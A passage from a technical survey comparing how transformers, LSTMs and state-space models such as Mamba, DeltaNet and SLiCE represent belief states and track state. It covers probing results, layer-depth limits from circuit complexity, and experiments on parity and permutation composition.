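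All four had four layers of width 64 and trained on 8-token sequences for 20,000 epochs with the same optimizer, learning rate and random seed. Two of the transformer runs used smaller and fewer batches. The networks matched in depth and width but not in the number of weights. Excluding biases, a transformer layer of this size has about 49,000 weights, an upper LSTM layer about 33,000 and an upper layer of the plain network about 8,000.

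The processes included Mess3 and three that no finite-state hidden Markov model can generate. For these three, an observer can still track everything relevant to the future with a few numbers and the same matrix update as before, but the numbers are no longer probabilities of hidden states. The words "quantum" and "post-quantum" refer to the mathematics of these compact descriptions, not to the hardware, since the networks run on ordinary computers.

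A linear map from the activations of all four layers to the correct beliefs fitted well in every design, but much worse in networks with random weights. For the transformer and the LSTM, the angles between beliefs in the fitted map matched the correct angles with an $R^2$ of 0.99 or more on the three main processes. The networks could instead have approximated the exotic processes by remembering the last three tokens, which gives up to 64 ordinary states. The activations fitted that description much worse, with an $R^2$ between 0.36 and 0.56 on the two exotic processes among those three.

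The next-token probabilities of the Bloch Walk, one of the exotic processes, already determine the belief, as they do for Mess3. A process called FRDN is more informative because it has only two tokens, too few for the next-token probabilities to determine the whole belief. The beliefs were linearly readable there too, in all four designs.

Riechers and colleagues call the geometry universal across architectures. Their results support this for what the activations contain, but the vectors play different roles. An LSTM carries forward the belief in its hidden state, whereas the belief in a transformer's final residual stream could be computed afresh from the 8 tokens. On the Bloch Walk, the error in reading the belief was higher in the early layers of both networks than in the later ones, and lowest when all layers were used together.

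Recurrent networks can also acquire beliefs when they learn to act rather than to predict tokens. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate how much reward each action would bring an agent that could observe only part of its situation. During training, the hidden states gained mutual information with the correct beliefs about variables that mattered for the best action, and lost it for irrelevant variables. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in whatever form. Agents whose networks reached higher mutual information also earned more reward. The information a recurrent network carries therefore depends on its task, and an agent can discard parts of the belief that a perfect predictor of its observations would need.

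Some models are designed to hold a belief state. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) modifies RWKV, a recurrent design with a fixed-size state, so that the agent chooses actions using an estimate and a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. The update itself does not guarantee that these two quantities agree with Bayes' rule, so the network would still have to learn a correct belief through training.

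### Counts in Mamba's recurrent state

Shai and colleagues expected to find the same belief geometry in Mamba but did not test it. The best evidence on state-space models comes from a different task, in which the unknown is fixed for the whole sequence. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, drew a new set of transition probabilities at random for every training sequence, so the network had to estimate them from the sequence itself. If the current token is $i$, the best possible prediction for token $j$ is

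$$\frac{n_{ij} + \beta}{\sum_k n_{ik} + S\beta}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is how often $j$ has followed $i$ so far, $S$ is the number of different tokens and $\beta$ comes from the distribution of the transition probabilities. After 0 1 1 0 1 1, for example, 1 has followed 1 twice and 0 has followed 1 once, so with $\beta = 1$ the next token is 1 with probability 3/5. The transition counts and the current token together are a sufficient statistic.

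A Mamba with a single layer learned this estimator almost exactly. Bondaschi and colleagues explain how with a stripped-down version of the model, whose recurrent state is a matrix with the update

$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + \tilde{x}_t b_t^{\top}$$

The short convolution lets the vector $b_t$ mark the token the process has just left and $\tilde{x}_t$ the one it has reached, so their product adds one to the count for that transition. With $a_t = 1$, the state keeps all earlier counts. To predict, the layer multiplies the state by a vector $c_t$ that selects the counts for the current token. Bondaschi and colleagues proved that this scheme can match the best estimator exactly, and in trained networks they found $a_t$ close to 1 and the counts for other tokens nearly canceled out. Unlike a probe, this analysis traces how the belief enters the state, persists there and reaches the output.

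Without the convolution, a one-layer Mamba failed even at a width of 1,000, but a two-layer Mamba succeeded. In another experiment, a special token marked a switch to new transition probabilities. The network learned to set $a_t$ to 0 at that token, which reset the counts to zero, and to 1 everywhere else.

Transformers needed two layers for the original task and matched the best estimator slightly less closely. A one-layer transformer failed unless Bondaschi and colleagues gave it a convolution too. They tuned the size and batch settings separately for each design, so the comparison doesn't control for model size.

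When the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens, the memory needed for the counts grows exponentially with $k$. With two possible tokens, there are $2^k$ contexts to keep counts for, and Bondaschi and colleagues prove that any recurrent model needs a state of at least $2^k(1-3\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits to stay within an error of $\varepsilon$. For $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 2,400 bits.

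### State capacity against context length

*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) compares how well the two designs maintain a belief. The study measured the models' predictions without reading their activations, so its results don't show where in the network the belief is held. In the basic task, each output is a fixed but unknown linear function of the input plus noise, and the belief is an estimate of that function. The score is regret, the total extra error compared with the best Bayesian predictor.

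In the simplest one-layer versions of both designs, a past observation's weight can depend only on how long ago it occurred. Arda and colleagues prove that under this restriction, linear attention, which omits the softmax, does best by averaging equally over a window. The state-space model does best with exponentially decaying weights, which achieve the lowest regret possible under the restriction. Even with its best window, linear attention has at least 15 percent more regret than the state-space model over long sequences.

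Practical models have similar tendencies. Arda and colleagues trained one-layer versions of Mamba-2 and a LLaMA-style transformer with 20 random seeds. Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret when the best estimate weights all past evidence equally, while the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's when older evidence should count exponentially less. Starting each network from weights that favored the pattern it handled less well largely closed both gaps, so they come mostly from what training finds rather than what the networks can represent. Piotrowski and colleagues also found that a transformer had learned decaying attention weights, even though transformers learn this pattern less readily.

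A further experiment tested which resources a transformer and Mamba-2 each rely on to predict rewards in a task with 30 options, where feedback arrived 16 steps late. A score of 0 means ignoring the history and 1 means matching the Bayesian predictor. Both designs needed to reach back 17 positions, which the transformer did through attention in the first of its two layers and Mamba-2 did through its convolution. Beyond that, once its attention heads had a total width of 16, the transformer's score depended almost entirely on its context length and passed 0.8 at 256 tokens. Mamba-2's score depended mainly on the size of its recurrent state and passed 0.8 at a total width of 128.

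For each size, Arda and colleagues picked the best run from the same kind of sweep, and they matched the designs by score rather than by number of weights. The smallest transformer memory that scored above 0.8 was 5.2 times as large as the smallest Mamba-2 memory that did. The advantage reversed when the network had to find the relevant earlier input by a matching key instead of a fixed delay. As the number of keys grew from 8 to 128, the transformer needed a total width of only 10 to 24 to pass 0.8, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly.

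## How far can a transformer pass a state from one position to the next?

The one-layer transformers that learned Mess3 computed the belief at each position without using the belief from the previous position. A deeper transformer can build on earlier results, but each time it does, it uses up a layer.

### Counting the layers

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write the residual stream after layer $k$ at position $t$ as

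$$r_t^{k} = h^{k}(r_1^{k-1}, \dots, r_t^{k-1})$$

where $h^k$ is the whole layer, attention and MLP together. Every input on the right comes from layer $k-1$. Later positions can therefore read what layer $k$ computes at position $t$ only from layer $k+1$ upward.

Suppose a network tracks an Othello board as a person would, by taking the board after the previous move and applying the new move to it. Let $\ell_t$ be the first layer after which the vector at move $t$ contains the current board. The network has to read the previous board from a lower layer, so

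$$\ell_t \ge \ell_{t-1} + 1, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad \ell_t \ge \ell_1 + (t - 1)$$

Every game starts from the same position, so the token for the first move determines the board after that move, and $\ell_1$ can be 0. In an 8-layer network, the board after move 2 is then ready after layer 1, and the board after move 9 is ready after layer 8, which leaves no layer to compute the board after move 10. A 60-move game needs 59 layers by this method, or 60 if the first move also takes a layer, as Nanda and colleagues count it.

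The number of layers in a transformer limits how many steps it can compute when each step depends on the one before. The distance between tokens is not the limit, since an attention head at move 60 can read the token for move 1 directly. So an 8-layer network may well represent the board at move 60, but it can't have computed it by replaying the game move by move.

Each layer might apply several moves at once. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) consider a network with $\sqrt{T}$ layers that each apply $\sqrt{T}$ updates. The network's width must grow exponentially with the number of updates per layer unless it exploits some structure in the updates. In Othello, eight layers that each applied eight moves would cover the game, but there are up to $60^8$ (about 170 trillion) sequences of eight squares, and the effect of each sequence also depends on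 the board it starts from.

### Updates that need no chain

For some tasks the network can skip the chain. For the lamp, it only has to count the T's and determine whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues do this with a single layer, but their MLP gets wider as the strings get longer, so they use a different network for each length. Their result is therefore consistent with the proof by Kozachinskiy and colleagues that no fixed one-layer transformer computes parity at every length.

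A lamp with separate "on" and "off" buttons is easier still, because its state depends only on the last button pressed, which one attention head can find. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) classifies tasks by what their updates do. Tasks whose updates only write fixed values, like these buttons, correspond to the star-free languages. These are a subset of the regular languages, the languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize, which cover all finite state tracking. A toggle is not star-free because its result depends on the old value.

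A task can also depend on the order of its inputs without requiring a long chain of computation. Liu and colleagues describe a walker on a line with a wall at each end, where a step into a wall has no effect. A network can work out the walker's present position by finding the last time the walker stood at a wall and adding up the steps since then. Two layers are enough for a line of any length and any number of steps, if the network has a max-pooling operation that standard transformers lack. In a trained network, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that picked out these visits to the walls.

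### Shuffling three objects and five

*Permutation composition* is the standard hard case. The network reads a series of shuffles and must give the final order of the objects. $S_n$ is the set of all shuffles of $n$ objects, so $S_3$ has 6 members and $S_5$ has 120. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) writes each shuffle as a string of digits, where the first digit is the new place of the first object, the second digit is the new place of the second, and so on. For example, 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects, turning ABCDE into DBCAE. Applying 12534 next gives DBAEC, but applying the two shuffles in the opposite order gives EBDAC.

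With three objects, the network can replace the chain with two rounds of counting. Every shuffle in $S_3$ can be built from a rotation, which turns ABC into CAB, and a swap of the last two places. Applying rotate, swap, rotate turns ABC into CAB, then CBA, then ACB, the same result as the swap alone. The two rotations cancel because the swap between them reverses the direction of the second. So the network can first count the swaps before each rotation, then add up the rotations, counting each as $+1$ after an even number of swaps and $-1$ after an odd number. The final order depends only on that sum modulo 3 and on whether the total number of swaps is odd.

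Liu and colleagues prove this more generally for *solvable* tasks, which break down into counters and resettable memories. A transformer can do any such task with a depth that depends on the number of states but not on the length of the sequence. The required width can be enormous, and part of it grows with the length because the MLPs have to store the remainder for every possible count. The five-object case does not break down this way because $S_5$ contains $A_5$, the smallest group that is not solvable. $A_5$ consists of the 60 shuffles that take an even number of swaps.

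### Combining updates in pairs

Shuffles do have one helpful property. A network can combine the third and fourth shuffles into a single one before it knows what the first two did. It can therefore combine neighbors, then combine the results, and double the stretch it covers each time. Here are four shuffles, where each position combines its own entry with that of the position one back in the first round and two back in the second:

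| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle read | 42315 | 12534 | 21345 | 12354 |
| After round 1 | 42315 | 32514 | 21534 | 21354 |
| After round 2 | 42315 | 32514 | 31524 | 31425 |
| Order of the objects | DBCAE | DBAEC | BDAEC | BDACE |

After round 1, position 4 contains the combined effect of shuffles 3 and 4. This is not a state, because it doesn't specify where the objects are. A probe for the order of the objects would fail there even though the network is halfway to the answer.

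Two rounds cover 4 shuffles and six cover 64. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can track any system with a finite number of states this way, with depth that grows as the logarithm of the sequence length. For $|Q|$ states, their MLP needs a width of order $|Q|^2$, because the summary of a stretch must give the end state for every possible starting state. That width is manageable for the 120 orders of five objects. For Othello, six rounds would cover 60 moves, but 64 squares with three possible contents allow about $3 \times 10^{30}$ boards. An 8-layer network could use this method only if it had a far more compact way to describe what a run of moves does to a board.

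### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Whether a cleverer method could track five objects in a fixed number of layers depends on two classes of problems from circuit theory, *TC⁰* and *NC¹*. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. TC⁰ contains the problems that such gates can solve in a fixed number of steps, however long the input, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. NC¹ allows the number of steps to grow with the logarithm of the length, but each gate takes only two inputs. NC¹ includes everything in TC⁰, and most complexity theorists expect it to be larger.

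Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that every number in the network has at most $c \log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens, which is enough to identify any position but too few to store the whole input in one number. A table of all possible inputs to an operation then has only polynomially many entries, and a circuit of depth 3 can look up the result. Attention also requires adding $n$ such numbers, which threshold gates can do in a fixed number of steps. Each layer therefore adds a fixed amount to the depth of the circuit.

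The result is also *uniform*, meaning that one program with very little memory can print the circuit for any length. Without this condition, the circuits for different lengths could be unrelated, and such a family can solve problems that no program can.

David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Liu and colleagues conclude that if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can track a non-solvable system at every length. Their theorem assumes logarithmic precision and a width that grows at most polynomially with length, and it holds even if the network has different weights for each length.

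As far as published results show, whether the two classes differ was still an open question in late November 2026. AI systems had by then settled several old problems in complexity theory, but the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, and none has a title that indicates a solution to this one. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), published on November 24, Lance Fortnow judged that the proof of a major algebraic conjecture gives no technique for separating traditional classes such as these. Wide belief in a conjecture is also weaker evidence for it than it used to be. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many hardness results assumed.

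If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, the theorem about five objects would no longer rule anything out. The layer count for Othello would still hold, because it depends only on how the network is connected. But that count applies only to networks that update the state one token at a time, whereas the theorem covers every method a transformer could use.

Neither result limits a network on short inputs. According to the theorem, a network of fixed depth fails once the sequence is long enough, but the theorem doesn't give that length.

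### How much depth is enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a *looped transformer*, which applies the same block of layers several times before it produces an output, can recognize any regular language. For strings of length $n$, their construction repeats a block of 8 layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and then applies 9 more layers. This comes to 57 layers for 60 tokens, almost one per token, but only 89 for 1,000 tokens.

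Merrill and Sabharwal's looped network improves on the logarithmic construction by Liu and colleagues by using one set of weights for all lengths instead of different weights for each length. It also keeps the residual connections, which the earlier construction removed. Its numbers again need on the order of $\log n$ bits. Merrill and Sabharwal idealize attention by having it spread its weight equally over the positions with the highest score. They also let each layer select which parts of the residual stream it reads.

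Most of the 8 layers in the repeated block only work out which positions should combine their results in the current round. If each round can have its own weights, 4 layers per round are enough, and the total is $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$. A 32-layer network can then handle any regular language up to 64 tokens. (Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107, which ignores the rounding.)

In a looped transformer, later positions can still use a vector from the third pass only from the next layer onward, so a looped network with a fixed number of passes faces the same bound as any network of that depth. Looping does allow the number of passes to increase for a longer input without adding weights.

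Extra width is a poor substitute. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the length, provided that a program with little memory can compute its weights. They also trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of shuffles from $A_5$, and recorded the last position at which the best network of each size was at least 95 percent accurate. With depth $d$ and width $w$, the fitted lines were

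$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8, \qquad n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7$$

The first holds for networks of width 512 and the second for networks with 6 layers. Adding about five layers doubles the length a network can handle, while doubling its width adds about seven tokens. To reach 60 tokens, a network of width 512 would need 13 layers. A 6-layer network would need a width of about 18,000, if the line continues beyond the largest width tested, 1,024.

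### A state formed in the last layer

A state that first forms in the last layer at position $t$ can affect only the prediction at $t$. When the network reads text that somebody else wrote, that prediction does not change the later tokens, so the state has no effect on later positions.

A network that generates text can also pass the state through the tokens it writes. The token it chooses at $t$ becomes the input at $t+1$, where its embedding enters at the bottom of the stack. A network that writes out the current state after every update can therefore use all its layers for the next one, and can continue the chain of updates indefinitely. This is one reason why writing out intermediate steps, known as a scratchpad or a chain of thought, helps with long computations. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* explicitly excludes networks that read their own output from its TC⁰ bound.

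The number of written steps matters, though. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a number of steps proportional to $\log n$ leaves a transformer within TC⁰, whereas the same number of extra passes through a looped block is enough to recognize any regular language. Each written token also carries little information, at most 16 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000. That is enough to specify any of the 120 orders of five objects, but an arbitrary filling of the 64 Othello squares takes 101 bits, or at least seven tokens.

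A *feedback transformer* can pass a state forward without writing it out as text. Its lower layers can attend to what the upper layers computed at earlier positions, so a state computed in the top layer at position $t$ is available to the bottom layer at $t+1$. The number of layers therefore no longer limits how many updates the network can chain. But position $t+1$ cannot start until position $t$ has finished, so the network is as sequential as an LSTM and loses the parallel training that makes transformers fast.

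### What trained networks do

Li and colleagues looked for these methods inside trained language models. They mostly took Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model pretrained on ordinary text, and trained it further on a million sequences of 100 shuffles from $S_3$ or $S_5$. The model had to give the current order after every shuffle. For each candidate method, they predicted the results of two tests. The first was a linear probe for the current order at each layer. In the second, called *prefix patching*, they changed the first shuffle, restored the original activations over the first $t$ positions at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back.

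The results of both tests were consistent with combination in pairs. The share of positions where a probe could read the current order grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the stretch covered. The length of the prefix that the experimenters had to restore also grew roughly exponentially with depth.

Some of the trained models used a variant in which the early layers first determined whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. The models then identified the correct order among the rest by combining stretches of shuffles. Only these models had attention heads that attended to the odd shuffles. Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models mostly combined stretches directly if they had first been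 trained on text, and mostly checked for odd or even first if they had not.

Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step updating. Twelve layers cannot chain 100 updates, so this method was impossible for most of the sequence. More surprisingly, no model solved $S_3$ entirely by counting, which takes only a fixed number of layers. The tests do not prove that the models run exactly these algorithms, because other mechanisms could produce the same patterns. The models were also trained to predict the state at every position, so there was no advantage in deferring the computation, as a model that predicts ordinary text might. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods to follow situations described in natural language.

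These methods work less reliably on sequences unlike those in training. The models that Li and colleagues trained were almost perfect up to about the training length, then quickly got worse. Those that combined stretches directly generally stayed accurate at longer lengths. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 systems, including $A_5$ and $S_5$, and the best of 20 runs reached over 99 percent accuracy on each at length 100. But on parity, accuracy fell when the test strings were longer than those in training or contained an unusual proportion of 1s, as one would expect if the network counts the 1s and has memorized which counts are odd. LSTMs trained on the same task remained perfect, as did transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write out each state while favoring recent tokens.

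A comparison on chess supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained networks on 10 million human games to give the complete position after every move. With one or two layers, the transformer did much worse than three recurrent designs with expressive state updates. With four layers, performance on human games was close to its ceiling, but the designs still performed differently on games of random legal moves at six layers. Walker and Lyons increased the width from 128 to 512 as they added layers, so their results do not show how much of the transformer's improvement came from the extra layers.

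## Do state-space models update a state as an LSTM does?

LSTMs and state-space models both carry a fixed-size state from token to token, but only the LSTM applies nonlinear functions to that state at every token. State-space models are a third case because they carry a state, as LSTMs do, but pass the results of nonlinear functions only to higher layers, as transformers do.

### Nonlinear steps and parallel computation

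In a state-space model, the number of nonlinear functions between the first token and the last prediction depends only on the number of layers, whereas an LSTM's state after 1,024 tokens can be the result of 1,024 nonlinear updates in a row. If a state-space model applies a nonlinear function to the state of layer 3 at token 10, layer 4 can use the result from token 10 onward, but layer 3 can't use it at token 11. An LSTM layer can use such a result at the next token, through its hidden state.

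In return, the state-space model trains faster, because two linear steps combine into one:

$$A_2(A_1 s + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,s + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

A *parallel scan* combines steps in pairs, like the shuffles in the previous section, and takes about 10 rounds for 1,024 tokens, while an LSTM needs 1,024 steps in sequence. *Structured Linear CDEs* (2025) reports that replacing a time-series model's nonlinear update with a linear one made training steps 20 times faster on average across six datasets and left average accuracy unchanged.

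The belief update for the noisy lamp sensor is linear, apart from the normalization, which can wait until the output. A linear layer could therefore hold that belief exactly if its $A_t$ could equal the sensor's matrices $T^{(x)}$. But Mamba's $A_t$ is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and never mixes with the others. No single set of coordinates makes both of the sensor's matrices diagonal, because their product depends on their order. The top left entry of the product is 0.136 for a reading of 1 followed by 0, and 0.130 for 0 followed by 1.

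### "The Illusion of State"

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the best-known result on this restriction. It proves that Mamba and its predecessor S4, which uses the same matrices at every position, can solve only problems in TC⁰, like transformers. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, neither model can compose arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles of five objects with a fixed number of layers.

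The proof starts by writing the state as a sum over all earlier inputs:

$$s_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \big(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\big)\, B_j\, x_j$$

The hard part is the long matrix product. If the matrices are diagonal, it splits into separate products of ordinary numbers, and threshold circuits can multiply a long list of numbers in a fixed number of steps. If all the matrices are the same, as in S4, the product is a power of one matrix, which such circuits can also compute. Adding up the terms takes another fixed number of steps. Each layer therefore adds a fixed amount to the depth of the circuit, however long the input is. This argument fails for matrices that change with the token and don't commute. Shuffles of five objects can be written as 5 × 5 matrices, so multiplying such matrices is at least as hard as composing the shuffles.

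Like the result for transformers, the theorem assumes logarithmic precision. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the theorem to numbers whose length in bits grows polynomially with the number of tokens. Merrill and colleagues also assume that the step-by-step update and the unrolled sum give the same answer, although rounding can make them differ slightly. An earlier proof that linear state-space models can simulate any recurrent network allowed infinitely many layers, so it does not conflict with their theorem.

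Merrill and colleagues tested networks on three tasks with 60 possible states each: addition modulo 60, composing even shuffles of five objects ($A_5$), and a task whose updates depend on order but form a solvable group. The networks had to give the current state after every token. For each sequence length, the researchers recorded the fewest layers a network needed to get more than 90 percent of the test sequences entirely right. A simple nonlinear recurrent network needed one layer for all three tasks at every length tested. So did a linear model that computes a full matrix $A_t$ from each token. On the two tasks where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences grew longer.

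Theory alone doesn't easily explain the result on the solvable task, since TC⁰ contains that task. Either these designs can't express the solution, or training doesn't find it. On the two order-dependent tasks, S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer and often needed fewer. Jiang found a similar ordering with 4-layer networks trained on sequences of 40 tokens and tested on up to 120. On parity, shuffles of three objects and bracket depth, LSTMs and their relatives performed best on the longer sequences, followed by Mamba and then transformers.

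### Tracking the lamp with one number

Even the lamp, which is far easier than five objects, defeats ordinary Mamba on long enough strings. In a diagonal layer, each number in the state follows its own rule $s_t = a\,s_{t-1} + b$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the token. If every token is a T, both stay constant:

| Number of T's | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = -1$, $b = 0$ | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
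| $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With a multiplier of −1, the sign gives the right answer indefinitely. For $0 \le a < 1$, the state after $k$ T's is

$$s_k = s^* + a^k (s_0 - s^*), \qquad s^* = \frac{b}{1-a}$$

so it approaches $s^*$ from one side and never turns back. In 16-bit floating point, the state in the second row reaches 2 after 12 T's and stays there, after which no later layer can tell odd from even. With $a = 1$ the state is a running count. The count does determine the answer, but a later layer must work out whether it is odd, and a 16-bit floating-point count gets stuck at 2,048 because 2,049 rounds back down.

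Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, proved that diagonal layers with no negative multipliers cannot solve parity at every length in finite precision. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, extended this to matrices of any shape and to any fixed number of layers. At least one layer must be able to produce a matrix with an eigenvalue that is negative or complex. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction. For a diagonal matrix, the eigenvalues are the multipliers.)

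The remedy for Mamba is to replace each multiplier $a$ with $2a - 1$, which widens the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] and requires no extra computing time. Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. They scaled the scores so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the best of three runs, the change raised Mamba's score on parity from 0.000 to 1.000. A transformer scored 0.022, and sLSTM, a recent LSTM variant that keeps the nonlinear recurrence, scored 1.000.

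### Rotations

Negative multipliers don't help Mamba count T's modulo 3. With real multipliers, a diagonal layer that reads a long run of T's eventually settles on one value or alternates between two, but counting modulo 3 requires a cycle of three. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number that isn't a power of 2 requires complex eigenvalues somewhere in the network.

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, add them by treating pairs of numbers in the state as points in a plane and rotating each point by an angle that depends on the token:

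$$s_t = e^{\Delta_t A_t} R_t\, s_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$$

Here $R_t$ contains one 2 × 2 rotation matrix per pair. The full model also adds a term for the previous input. Rotating by a half turn at every T tracks the lamp, and rotating by a third of a turn counts T's modulo 3. To save time, the software leaves the state unrotated and instead rotates the vectors used to write to it and read from it, much as many transformers do to encode position.

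On parity, Mamba-3 scored 100 percent and Mamba-2 scored 0.9 percent, on a scale where 0 is guessing. Mamba-3 scored only 2.3 percent without the rotations and 1.6 percent with fixed rotations that ignore the token. So the improvement comes from making the rotation angle depend on the token.

Rotations in a plane commute, so their product can't represent the order of a series of shuffles. The proof for diagonal matrices probably also applies to rotations, since threshold circuits can also multiply a long list of complex numbers in a fixed number of steps. Lahoti and colleagues use "state tracking" mainly for solvable tasks such as parity.

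### Reflections and small matrices

A layer that tracks order has to mix the numbers in its state. DeltaNet, a linear recurrent design, does this with a matrix $H$ that works as a lookup table. In the notation of Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, with keys $k_t$ of length 1,

$$H_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\, H_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

The layer removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of the value stored under the key $k_t$ and writes the same fraction of the new value $v_t$. At $\beta_t = 1$ the new value replaces the old one. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) adds a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole old state, so the layer can also clear everything at once.

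In the direction of the key, the eigenvalue is $1 - \beta_t$. DeltaNet normally keeps $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, so it can't track the lamp. If $\beta_t$ can go up to 2, the matrix can be a reflection. For the key $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ it is

$$I - 2kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the first two rows of the state. One such layer can follow any number of swaps among five objects. Swaps can produce all 120 orders, so this is the hard problem itself, spelled out one swap at a time. When Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on it, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned it fully, while five layers with the usual range got only slightly beyond the training length. Mamba did poorly with either range, as one would expect from a layer that is still diagonal.

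A single token may also stand for a shuffle that moves more than two objects. DeltaProduct applies $n_h$ reflections per token, each with its own key, which is enough for shuffles that move up to $n_h + 1$ objects. Siems and colleagues trained one-layer networks on sequences of up to 128 shuffles and tested them on sequences of up to 512. Shuffles of three objects needed two reflections per token and shuffles of five needed four, in line with the theory. Shuffles of four objects needed only two, instead of the three expected from the theory. The 24 shuffles of four objects behave exactly like the rotations of a cube, and any rotation in three dimensions can be made from two reflections.

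The trained network had learned this solution. In one attention head, both values of $\beta$ were close to 2 for all 24 shuffles, and three directions accounted for over 95 percent of the variation in the keys. The network was rotating a state in three dimensions, so someone looking only for a list of which object is where could miss it.

Adding layers did not make up for having too few reflections per token. With one reflection per token, even a five-layer model failed to learn shuffles of four objects. A two-layer model did badly on three objects, although Siems and colleagues prove that a two-layer solution exists.

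SLiCE, introduced in *Structured Linear CDEs*, uses a more general matrix. The most flexible linear update is a full matrix computed from each token. Merrill and colleagues prove that one layer with this update can recognize any regular language, by giving each possible state its own coordinate. But multiplying two full $d \times d$ matrices takes about $d^3$ multiplications. SLiCE can instead use matrices with small blocks along the diagonal. For a state of 128 numbers, using blocks of 4 reduces the count from about 2.1 million multiplications to 2,048. *Universal Time Series Generation with Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) notes that products of such matrices keep the same blocks, so the parallel scan still takes little computation. According to *Structured Linear CDEs*, the block version is as expressive as the full version if the state can be as wide as necessary, but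 what a state of a given size can do is still an open question.

| Design | What multiplies the old state | What one layer can follow | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | Numbers from 0 to 1 | Separate "on" and "off" buttons | 0.203 ms per update |
| Mamba, wider range | Numbers from −1 to 1 | The lamp's toggle | Same as Mamba |
| Mamba-3 | Rotations in a plane | Counts modulo a fixed number | 0.156 ms per update |
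| Gated DeltaNet, wider range | One reflection and a gate | Swaps of two objects | 0.257 ms per update |
| DeltaProduct | $n_h$ reflections | Shuffles that move up to $n_h + 1$ objects | 6 ms for one reflection, 20 ms for four |
| SLiCE | Small full matrices | More with larger blocks | About $d b^2$ multiplications for blocks of size $b$ |
| LSTM | Nonlinear functions | Any system with finitely many states | One serial step per token |

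The times in the first, third and fourth rows come from Lahoti and colleagues, who measured a single generation step in 16-bit precision for a batch of 128 sequences. They wrote the Mamba-3 code with newer tools than the code they compared it with, so its faster speed may not come from the design. Siems and colleagues timed DeltaProduct on a different chip with 8,192 tokens, so their times can be compared only with each other.

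An LSTM keeps one advantage over all these linear designs, which is that its update can depend nonlinearly on its state. Othello has far too many possible boards for a linear layer to give each one its own coordinate. A compact state with a few numbers per square is small enough, but which discs a move flips depends nonlinearly on the current board, and a linear layer can't apply such a rule to its own state. It would have to pass the board up a layer at every move, and would run out of layers as a transformer does. An LSTM doesn't have this limit, though a single LSTM layer may be too simple to work out the flips in one step.

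### What plain state-space models can track

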